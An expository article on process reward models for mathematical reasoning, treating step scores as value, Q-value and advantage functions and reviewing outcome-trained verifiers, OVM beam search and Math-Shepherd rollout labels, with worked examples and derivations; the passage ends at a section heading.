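# Process rewards as value and advantage functions of an outcome reward

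## Outcome rewards, step scores, values and advantages

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps and ends with an answer. The easiest way to grade the solution is to compare the final answer with a known one and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This grade is called an outcome reward, and it doesn't show which steps helped and which did harm. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore also trained models that score each step. These are called process reward models (PRMs) or, more plainly, step verifiers. The older outcome verifier, or outcome reward model (ORM), learns from whether final answers are correct and scores complete solutions.

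Step verifiers are used mainly for search at the time of answering and for reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, one form of search, a model writes N complete solutions and the verifier picks one. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished solutions, samples several candidate next steps for each, scores every result and carries only the highest-scoring ones forward. In reinforcement learning, the step scores serve as extra rewards, so training can strengthen or weaken individual steps instead of treating a whole solution as one success or failure.

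Both uses require deciding what a step's score should measure. When a step verifier learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, its score estimates the chance that a particular model, continuing from that step, will reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning researchers have called this quantity the value function for decades, and their vocabulary fits text unusually well.

### Text as states and actions

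*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a small algebra problem as an illustration. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. A solver might call the numerator x, write the denominator as 3x − 7, set x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiply to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), expand to get 5x = 6x − 14, and finish with x = 14.

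A prefix is the problem plus the steps so far. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat the prefix as the state and the next step as the action. A policy is a rule for sampling the next step given the prefix. The policy here is a language model with its sampling settings, so the same model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, is a different policy. A rollout is one completion sampled from a prefix through to a final answer.

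The boundary between steps is a convention. Setlur and colleagues split at line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their model to put each step on its own line. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) and *From r to Q* (2024) instead treat each token, roughly a word fragment, as an action. The choice makes little difference to the definitions, because a step is a string of tokens and its probability is the product of their probabilities.

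Text is a convenient case because each action has only one possible result. If a model writes "5x = 6x − 14", it always ends up with the old text plus that line, so the only randomness is in which step the policy picks. A robot that turns its wheels on gravel, by contrast, may end up in any of several places.

For a model that only writes mathematics, the transition is deterministic. When a model works with tools, the next state also contains whatever a web search or program call returned, so *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among actions, treats the transition as random.

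### Value, Q-value and advantage

Write s for a prefix, a for a possible next step, π for a policy and R for the outcome reward. Three quantities follow.

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid \text{start from } s,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest}\,]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid \text{start from } s,\ \text{take step } a,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest}\,]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

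The value V is the expected outcome reward when the policy π continues from the prefix to the end. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is the probability of a right answer. The Q-value is the same expectation with the next step fixed. The advantage is the Q-value minus V, and it measures how much that step raises or lowers the expected reward. Han and Hu define all three at the token level without discounting, so a right answer after 3,000 tokens counts as much as one after 30.

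Because appending text has a certain result, and because no reward arrives before the end, the Q-value of a step equals the value of the prefix which that step produces. (For the last step there is nothing left to write, and the Q-value is just the outcome reward.) So the advantage can also be written as

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s \text{ followed by } a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

which is the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. Setlur and colleagues call this change progress. A practical consequence is that one function over prefixes is enough. Anyone who can estimate V before and after a step gets Q and A without further work, and this is also why papers on step verifiers slide between "value" and "Q-value" without much harm. With tools in play the shortcut fails in its simple form, and the Q-value becomes an average over the values of the possible results.

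The value of a prefix is the average of the Q-values of the possible next steps, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. A policy's advantages at any prefix therefore average to zero under that policy. A step can have a positive advantage only if the policy sometimes takes a worse step at the same prefix. If the policy always takes the same step, that step has an advantage of zero, however good it is.

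Nobody can compute these expectations exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate them by sampling. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers sample N continuations of a prefix from π and use K/N as the estimate, where K is the number that reach the right answer. The estimate is rough when N is small. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second batch from the same prefix can easily produce a different K. If the true chance of reaching the right answer is 0.40, the standard error with eight continuations is about 0.17.

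The superscript π is important but easy to omit. Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. Their formula includes no policy, although some model has to write the continuations. Qiao and colleagues keep the policy in the notation, so the same prefix can have a different chance of success under each policy.

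### Correct steps and promising positions

Human graders can give steps a different kind of score. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people read solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and mark each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also moved towards the solution, and all other steps were negative. The labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't be tied to one method. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of those solutions are wrong but were rated highly by the verifier in use at the time.

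The team trained a step verifier to predict these labels, so its score on a step is the predicted probability that the step is correct. They multiplied the step scores to score the whole solution. They counted neutral steps as positive, so the score does not reflect the part of the label concerned with progress. When choosing among 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out problems, the verifier picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both an outcome verifier and a majority vote. The team notes that the two verifiers' training sets were not comparable, but the ordering was the same in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both and replaced human graders with the large step verifier.

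That definition of correctness does not depend on the policy. The step "5x = 6x − 14" follows from the line before it, regardless of which policy writes the next line.

The two kinds of score also behave differently after a mistake. Labelers stopped at the first negative step, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule because it is unclear what a correct step would be after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes the rule by attaching the label to the prefix. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the label can never recover. A value, by contrast, rises again if the policy goes back and repairs the mistake, because a right answer becomes more likely.

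So a correct step may leave a solution with almost no chance of success, and an incorrect one may leave it with a fairly good chance. Lightman and colleagues give an example of the first. Asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, their solution-writing model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, so the value of the bare problem under that policy is about 0.001. One successful solution begins by noting that 100° is not a special angle and that some identities will be needed. A grader would readily mark this step correct, but it presumably barely changes the chance of success, since most attempts fail later, when the model chooses which identities to use.

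How step scores should be combined depends on what they measure. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that multiplying values makes no sense, because each value already estimates the final outcome and the estimates overlap. A product of values would penalize a finished, correct solution to a hard problem because its early values were low.

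Researchers disagree about which of the two a step verifier should measure because they want it for different purposes. Lightman and colleagues want models to follow reasoning that people endorse, and they worry about solutions that reach the right answer by bad steps, which still earn the full outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues want more right answers. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong lines to reach one, and that penalizing those lines could hinder it. The term "process reward model" covers both kinds of verifier, so the disagreement is easy to miss. Gadetsky and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use the term to mean step correctness, while others mean something like a value function.

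### One slip, two solvers

In the earlier fraction problem, a solver at the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) might next write either the correct expansion, 5x = 6x − 14 (step a), or 5x = 6x − 7 (step b), having forgotten to multiply the 7. Step b leads to x = 7, but the solver can still recover. Substituting back gives 7/14, which is 1/2 and not 2/5, so a solver that checks will find the error.

The percentages in this example are invented. The base policy, the model whose steps are being scored, writes a and b equally often. It succeeds 40% of the time from a and 4% from b, so its value before the step is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22. A much stronger solver writes a with probability 0.9 and succeeds 98% of the time from a and 96% from b, because it nearly always checks. Its value before the step is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.978.

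| | Base policy | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing a | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Value before the step | 0.22 | 0.978 |
| Q-value of a (sound) | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Q-value of b (slip) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Advantage of a | +0.18 | +0.002 |
| Advantage of b | −0.18 | −0.018 |

The two candidate steps are the same text in both columns, and a human grader would mark a correct and b incorrect in either case, so all the differences between the columns come from the policy. Step b has a Q-value of 0.96 under the strong solver, more than double that of step a under the base policy, so reading Q-values as degrees of correctness would be badly misleading. Advantages keep the right sign here, but the gap between the two steps shrinks from 0.36 under the base policy to 0.02 under the strong solver, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Making the gap twice its standard error takes about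 nine rollouts from each step with the base policy and about 580 with the strong solver.

Setlur and colleagues describe an extreme version of this case, in which a strong policy completes the solution after either a correct or an incorrect step, so both steps have an advantage of zero. Because a policy that is better at math can be a worse source of step scores, they pick a separate policy to measure progress.

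Real models do seem to differ in how often they recover from their own mistakes. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before answering, with ordinary instruction-following models. They had GPT-4o mark failures in the written reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of the solutions with at least one marked failure, compared with 17.8% for the other models. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the thinking models recovered less often, in 11.1% of such solutions compared with 24.5%, so recovery depends on the task as well as the model.

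This evidence for the example is weaker than it looks. The list of failures includes "lucky guess", which by definition comes with a right answer. Each group of models was also recovering from its own errors, which may have differed in severity. A direct test would have each model finish the same flawed prefix.

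## Verifiers trained on final answers that score unfinished solutions

A model can learn a value function without fresh completions sampled from each prefix. Researchers sample whole solutions from a policy and label every prefix of a solution 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then train a model to predict the label from the prefix. Although nobody grades individual steps, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the value of the prefix under the policy that wrote the solutions.

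### Why the best prediction is the value

Take one prefix s and write p for the probability that a solution passing through it ends with the right answer. The label y is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the model outputs the number f for this prefix, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(f-y)^2 \mid s] = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the error is smallest when f = p. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, has the expected value

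$$-p\log f-(1-p)\log(1-f)$$

Its slope in f is (f − p)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative when f < p and positive when f > p, so the minimum is again at f = p.

It remains to say what p is. The policy π wrote the solutions, and the prefix contains everything π had in front of it when it went on. So p is the chance that π, continuing from s, reaches the right answer:

$$f^{*}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid s\,] = P(R = 1 \mid s,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest}) = V^{\pi}(s)$$

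In the fraction problem, suppose 100 solutions by the base policy pass through the line 5x = 2(3x − 7). On average, 50 continue with the correct expansion and 20 of those succeed, while the other 50 make the slip and 2 of those succeed. The average label is 22/100 = 0.22 at the shared line, 20/50 = 0.40 after the correct expansion and 2/50 = 0.04 after the slip. These are the base policy's values from the earlier table.

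Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove that on a finite training set, a model free to choose a separate number for every prefix minimizes squared error by outputting the average label of the training solutions that contain the prefix. But a prefix of a hundred tokens will rarely occur twice in a sampled dataset, so this average is usually a single label. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore memorize how each solution ended and output zero or one for nearly every such prefix. To estimate the value instead, the model has to treat similar prefixes alike, so that its prediction averages over many near-copies. This requires enough capacity to represent the value function, and enough data that memorizing is not the easier way to reduce the loss.

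A verifier's score for a prefix also depends on which models wrote the training solutions and how researchers selected them. If two models supplied the solutions, the best prediction is an average of their values, weighted by how likely each model is to have written the prefix. Dropping half of the failed solutions to balance the dataset raises the average label of a prefix with a value of 0.40 to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.30), or about 0.57. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome verifier on uniformly sampled solutions and did no rebalancing. They decided against training it on the PRM800K solutions alone, because they had picked most of those for being wrong.

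The derivation also does not cover prefixes that the policy would almost never write, which may well include unfinished solutions from a stronger model or a person. The training loss barely constrains the verifier's predictions on these prefixes.

The value of a finished solution is its outcome reward, so one trained model can act as an outcome verifier on finished solutions and as a value function on unfinished ones. Game-playing programs used this kind of training earlier. For example, the value network of the Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the winner of games that one of the program's policies played against itself (Silver, 2016).

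### A score after every token

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems for only two passes, because its samples soon became too alike and a verifier needs varied solutions to learn from. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labeled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a verifier on the labeled solutions for a single pass.

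The verifier is a language model, usually starting from a copy of the model that writes the solutions, with one additional output, a number read after every token. The team trained it with squared error and found that using cross-entropy instead made a negligible difference, as one would expect if both losses have the same optimum.

By default, the verifier predicted the outcome after every token, and Cobbe and colleagues describe it as a "token-level value function". They compared it with a verifier that made one prediction, after the whole solution. Predicting at every token is a harder and noisier task, and the token-level verifier improved more slowly at first. But it ended up ahead and was still improving late in training, when the other had begun to overfit. They suggest that predicting throughout a solution pushes the model towards assessing the reasoning instead of memorizing the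 right final answers.

A further experiment added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes memorizing harder. With dropout, the verifier that predicted only at the end did about as well as the one that predicted at every token. The gain from predicting values at intermediate points therefore seems to have come largely from reduced overfitting, at least for ranking finished solutions.

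The team used the scores only to rank finished solutions. With the full training set and 100 candidates per problem, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. With small training sets, the verifier gave no benefit. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then fell. The team suspects that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Lightman and colleagues later trained their outcome verifier in the same way, with the same target at every token. This in effect made it a value function over prefixes, but they used only its score at the last token.

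The intermediate scores are still informative. Cobbe and colleagues show them for five hand-picked solutions. In one correct solution, the score starts out uncertain and climbs, which they attribute to the large share of wrong solutions in the training data. A value should also start by reflecting how often the policy solves such problems, then approach 1 or 0 as the outcome becomes settled. In another solution, the score declines and then ends low after a clear mistake, a total of $64 instead of $88.

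A third example doesn't fit, because the verifier gives a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues regard the low score as correct, but it is an error as an estimate of the value, since the training label for such a solution is 1. One hand-picked case proves little, but a group at DeepMind measured the same tendency a year later.

### Agreement with human step labels

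In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained two verifiers on GSM8K from a 70-billion-parameter language model. Both predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The outcome-trained verifier learned from 96 sampled solutions per problem, with every step labeled by whether the solution's final answer was correct. For the step-trained verifier, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, and the team labeled the steps before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

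The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect or that must be undone before the correct solution can be reached. The second condition concerns later steps, so these human labels are somewhat closer to a value than labels of correctness alone would be.

The team then compared predictions with labels on 162 held-out solutions containing 913 steps. The verifier trained only on outcome labels agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%).

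A good value function would produce some of this gap. In a five-step solution whose first mistake is in step 4, the human labels are correct for the first three steps and incorrect for the last two, while the outcome label is incorrect for all five. If the policy usually succeeds when the steps so far are correct and usually fails after a mistake, the value is above one half for the first three steps and below it for the last two. Rounded to the nearer label, the value matches the human labels at every step but the outcome label at only two. The outcome label on an early step depends on steps that haven't been written yet, so at a prefix with a value of 0.7, even a perfect predictor will be wrong about the outcome 30% of the time.

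The models of that period probably met this condition. Cobbe and colleagues noted that models that generate one token at a time had no mechanism for correcting their errors, and that solutions that went off course quickly became unrecoverable. When a mistake nearly always ruins the answer, the chance of success drops as soon as a step is wrong.

At the last step, however, the answer is already written, so chance can't explain the result. The two kinds of label differ there only for solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and a perfect value function would always match the outcome label. Uesato and colleagues checked the last step separately and found that the verifier still agreed more closely with the human labels. They suspect that recognizing correct steps is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one written. If so, the verifier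 falls short of the optimum in the derivation, and its errors lean towards step correctness.

The outcome-trained verifier's effect on which solutions get chosen also suggests that it recognizes more than right answers. Among solutions with right answers, 11.4% contained a wrong step when the team chose solutions by majority vote, and 4.4% did when the outcome-trained verifier helped choose. A verifier that only recognized right answers could not have lowered this share, since all the solutions counted have right answers. The share was 3.5% with the step-trained verifier, but the figures are too noisy to tell the two verifiers apart. The 4.4% could have been anything from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether one or both annotators had to object to a step.

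There are reasons to be careful with the 85% and 77%. To save annotation effort, the team labeled only problems that the majority vote got wrong, and apparently did the same for the held-out solutions. Wrong answers are more common on those problems than on the ones the outcome-trained verifier learned from. A verifier with accurate scores overall could therefore score these solutions too high, which would reduce its agreement with the outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

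The two verifiers also did almost equally well at choosing right answers, with error rates of 14.8% for the outcome-trained verifier and 14.1% for the step-trained one. This doesn't show that the kind of label is unimportant, because the step-trained verifier started from the other's parameters and then saw a fairly small human dataset. Lightman and colleagues attribute the similar error rates to the amounts of data. In their own experiments, a little step supervision matched a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision did better when there was more of it.

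Uesato and colleagues also used the verifiers to score unfinished solutions. At each step they sampled 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. Compared with ranking finished solutions, this raised the error rate by about 1 percentage point with the step-trained verifier and 3 with the outcome-trained one. When the first author inspected the failures, they seemed to come mostly from the policy, since all 96 candidates for a step often made the same mistake. The team describes these results as preliminary. The search also kept only one partial solution at a time, so it couldn't reverse a bad choice.

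### Choosing among partial solutions

Yu and colleagues focused on using partial scores. They named their verifier an outcome-supervised value model, or OVM, and trained it much as Cobbe and colleagues had. They first fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, to write solutions. They then sampled 100 solutions per training problem, which gave 747,300 labeled solutions for GSM8K, and trained a copy of the fine-tuned model with squared error to predict the outcome at every token.

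The difference is that they used the value model to guide a beam search. The search keeps b partial solutions at each step and samples K/b continuations of each, for a total of K candidates. The value model scores the candidates, and the search returns the finished solution with the highest score. If b equals K, the search discards nothing before the end and only ranks finished solutions, so the same model can be tested with and without the intermediate scores.

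They argue that correctness labels are the wrong guide for such a search because the labels assess the steps already taken, not whether a partial solution is likely to lead to a correct answer. In Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't be combined to make 24. The step "3 × 4 = 12" is also correct, and it leaves 1, 2 and 12, which multiply to 24.

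To test the argument, Yu and colleagues trained two more models on the same solutions. One learned to predict whether each step was correct. The other learned to predict whether each step was both correct and helpful. In Game of 24, a step counted as helpful if it belonged to one of the winning solutions a program had enumerated. The table gives the accuracy of all three models on Game of 24 with a budget of 20 candidates.

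| Partial solutions kept | Outcome labels (OVM) | Correctness labels | Correct-and-helpful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no pruning) | 65.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 27.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 24.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 6.0% | 72.7% |

Without a verifier, the Llama2 model's most likely answer was right 11% of the time. Keeping fewer partial solutions gives the scores more influence over the search. As fewer were kept, accuracy with correctness labels fell to 6%, worse than with no verifier, while accuracy with outcome labels rose and stayed well above that of ranking finished solutions. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 100, the best setting for the value model reached 98.3%, compared with 95.3% for ranking alone.

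The helpfulness labels in this game approximate the value under a perfect player, since they depend on whether a step is part of some winning solution. The outcome labels reflect a fallible 7-billion-parameter model's chances of success. Search worked about equally well with either, although the model trained on helpfulness labels learned faster. In a small game with plenty of samples, the outcomes of an imperfect policy were enough to find most of the useful steps.

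The argument is much weaker on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 label the steps as correct, incorrect or unnecessary, and counted unnecessary steps as correct but unhelpful. The correctness labels matched the correct-and-helpful labels 98.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% in Game of 24. Few correct steps in these word problems are unnecessary, so a model that recognizes correct steps also recognizes promising ones. With Llama2 and 20 candidates, the best accuracies were 69.0% for outcome labels, 69.6% for correctness labels and 71.3% for correct-and-helpful labels. The main reason to use outcome labels here is that they needed only one reference answer for each of 7,473 problems, whereas step labels took about 2.6 million separate judgments.

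The gain from searching is also smaller on GSM8K. With Llama2, guiding the search by value instead of ranking finished solutions raised accuracy from 65.5% to 69.0% with 20 candidates and from 71.9% to 73.8% with 100. With the stronger Mistral model, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.6% with 20 candidates, and both methods reached 84.7% with 100. These comparisons slightly favor the search, because Yu and colleagues report its best result over several beam sizes, while plain ranking has only one setting.

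The beam-size results also agree with the DeepMind team's experience. When Yu and colleagues kept a single partial solution, using Llama2 and 20 candidates, accuracy on GSM8K was 55.9%, almost ten points below plain ranking. Keeping two raised it to 67.8%. The correctness-trained model reached 66.8% with a single partial solution, so the outcome-trained scores were apparently less reliable for making an irreversible choice on these problems.

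The value of a prefix also assumes that the base policy will finish the solution unaided, but the search keeps selecting steps after the prefix is scored. A prefix from which the policy fails alone but would succeed with some help therefore scores too low. The search also favors prefixes whose scores are too high, and this problem grows with the search budget.

Yu and colleagues tried this approach on small models, and later work still uses it. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the same labeling to competition mathematics, giving every token the final outcome as its label. Besides right and wrong, its classifier has a third class for solutions that exceed the length limit. The predicted chance of a right answer guides a beam search over blocks of text.

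### One outcome for a whole solution

A single outcome is an unbiased label for a prefix, since outcomes average to the prefix's value over many solutions, but it is very noisy. At a prefix with a value of 0.40, the label is either 0 or 1 and its standard deviation is about 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the average of eight rollouts. The noise is greatest at values near 0.5, which tend to occur before a solution is settled. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) finds that, in a model trained to reach a target number by arithmetic, the correctness of the final answer becomes easier to read from internal activations as the solution proceeds.

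Having many prefixes per solution helps less than it might seem to, because they all get their label from the same outcome. The GSM8K solutions that Yu and colleagues sampled contain about 3.4 million labeled steps but only 747,300 outcomes. If a solution fails by bad luck near the end, all its earlier prefixes receive the same misleading zero, and averaging over its steps doesn't remove the error.

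Sharing one label across a solution also hides each step's advantage, because the labels before and after a step are always equal and their difference is zero whether the step helped or hurt. The model can learn a step's contribution only by comparing different solutions that resemble each other up to that step. In the fraction example, a solution with the correct expansion and one with the slip will have the same label 59% of the time, usually because both fail.

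Lightman and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, because the verifier must infer where a wrong solution went wrong. They note that this gets harder on harder problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere and one more failure adds little information. Their trigonometry problem, which the solution writer gets right in 0.1% of attempts, is an extreme case. There is about a 90% chance that a sample of 100 solutions contains no correct one, and every prefix, good or bad, would then get the label 0.

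Other labels look wrong because the solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. More samples won't fix these labels, because the value counts a lucky right answer as a success. In their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues gave each solution a single label based on their large step verifier's verdict instead of a check of the final answer. The outcome verifier trained on these labels was noticeably better at choosing solutions, even though they judged its choices by final answers. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues ranked finished Game of 24 solutions, the outcome-trained model did best partly because it accepted solutions with wrong intermediate steps that still passed the final check.

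Noise from chance shrinks with more data. The direct way to reduce it is to sample many rollouts from each prefix and average their outcomes. This gives each step its own label, but the policy has to generate a new batch of completions for every step.

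## Math-Shepherd and labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses these extra completions, sampled on a large scale, in place of human step labels. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. The model that writes the completions, called the completer, is the rollout policy, so every label depends on how well the completer solves problems.

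### From sampled solutions to step labels

The team trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. For each step, they gave the solution up to that step to the completer, LLemma-7B, which finished it eight times. They compared the eight final answers with the reference answer.

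In the fraction problem, suppose a prefix ends with the correct expansion, 5x = 6x − 14, and three of the eight completions reach x = 14. The soft label for this step is 3/8, and the hard label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded. If all eight had failed, both labels would be 0.

Finally, the team trained a verifier with cross-entropy to predict the label from the prefix. They chose hard labels for convenience, since they could then train the verifier like any other language model, using one reserved token for steps that have potential and another for steps that have none.

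Math-Shepherd fine-tuned its completer on MetaMATH, an augmented version of the training sets, so the completer had already trained on the problems whose steps it labeled. When the relevant questions were removed from a completer's training data, its labels matched human labels clearly less well, and Math-Shepherd concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions beforehand. This training changes the completer's chance of success, and therefore the quantity that the labels estimate.

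### Results in reranking and reinforcement learning

The team tested the verifier by sampling 256 solutions per problem and selecting the one whose lowest step score was highest. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of a majority vote and of an outcome verifier trained on the same solutions.

| Solution writer | Test set | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
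| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH-500 | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | MATH-500 | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH-500 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The step verifier led the outcome verifier by about 1 point on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500. The team suggests that a single outcome label works well on GSM8K because its solutions need fewer steps. Both verifiers did better on MATH-500 when the team combined them with voting, adding up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. The step verifier then led by 1 to 3 points.

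These comparisons hold the number of labeled solutions fixed but not the amount of sampling. Labeling the outcome of a ten-step solution requires no further sampling, while labeling its steps takes 80 completions. The results therefore show that a verifier learns more from a given set of solutions when rollouts are used to label the steps, but not that rollouts are a better use of computing time than sampling more solutions and training an outcome verifier on them.

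Math-Shepherd also used a step verifier to reward the model at the end of each step during reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The accuracy of Mistral-7B's most likely answer rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a single reward at the end from an outcome verifier, accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%. LLaMA2-7B showed the same ordering with smaller gains on MATH, from 19.2% to 21.6% with step rewards and to 20.8% with the outcome verifier.

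After this training, the step verifier became less useful for selecting Mistral's answers. On MATH-500, it beat majority voting before training (37.3% to 35.1%) but trailed it afterwards (41.1% to 42.3%). The team thinks the original verifier was not good enough to supervise the improved model.

### What the soft and hard labels estimate

Let q be the completer's value at a prefix. The N completions are independent, so the number of successes K follows a binomial distribution with mean Nq. The soft label K/N therefore has mean q for every N. By the same argument as for outcome labels, the best prediction of a soft label is q, so a verifier trained on soft labels estimates the completer's value function.

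The hard label is 0 only if all N completions fail, which happens with probability (1 − q)^N. Its mean is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{hard label}] = 1-(1-q)^N$$

The expected value of a hard label is also a success rate, but for a policy that makes N attempts from the prefix and has a perfect judge to pick a correct answer if there is one. Setlur and colleagues later use best-of-K policies of this kind as provers. Raising N makes a soft label less noisy without changing the quantity it estimates, but it does change the quantity a hard label estimates.

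| Completer's chance q | Mean hard label, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the fraction example, the base policy has a 0.04 chance of succeeding after the slip and a 0.40 chance after the correct expansion, so the two steps' values differ by 0.36. If the base policy is also the completer, the steps' mean hard labels differ by 0.70 with eight completions and by 0.07 with 64. As N grows further, the mean hard label approaches 1 for any prefix from which the completer can succeed.

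The same effect appears in a small check in Math-Shepherd, which compared manual annotations of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions with hard labels from a LLaMA2-70B completer. At N = 4 the labels matched the annotations on 86% of the steps, but agreement fell as N increased, which the paper attributes to false positives. The formula predicts this, because a flawed step with q = 0.04 gets a hard label of 1 about 15% of the time at N = 4 and 48% at N = 16. The soft labels moved closer to the manual annotations as N grew.

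Despite this, verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The team suggests that the hard labels were already good. Another reason is that 1 − (1 − q)^N always rises with q, so two perfectly trained verifiers, one for each kind of label, would rank all prefixes in the same order. They would give their lowest score to the same step in each solution and therefore choose the same solution under the team's rule.

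This equivalence no longer holds when one score is subtracted from another. A policy's advantages average to zero over its own next steps, but changes in the mean hard label do not. Before the expansion in the fraction problem, the base policy's value is 0.22, which corresponds to a mean hard label of 0.86 with eight completions. After it, the mean is either 0.98 or 0.28 with equal probability, which averages to 0.63. The score drops by 0.23 on average at this step because eight completions sampled before the expansion can include both versions of it, while eight sampled afterwards all share one version. Using the change in a hard-label score as an advantage would penalize the base policy's steps on average, even when they are no worse than usual.

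### The sampling error of a rollout label

The standard error of a soft label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

With q = 0.3 and eight completions, the standard error is 0.16, and about 6% of the time all eight fail and the label is 0. An advantage is estimated as the difference between two such estimates. If both chances are near 0.3 and the two batches are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.21/8), or 0.23. That is larger than the advantage of the correct expansion in the fraction example, which is 0.18.

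Eight completions per prefix are too few to measure the advantage of one step in one solution. Reducing the error of the difference to 0.05 takes 2 × 0.21/0.05² = 168 completions per prefix, so a ten-step solution would need about 1,700 completions instead of 80.

Noisy step labels estimated from fresh completions can still be enough to train a verifier, because the verifier averages over many similar prefixes. The errors in these labels are independent at neighboring prefixes, unlike the errors in labels copied from a single final outcome.

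### Binary search and a shared tree

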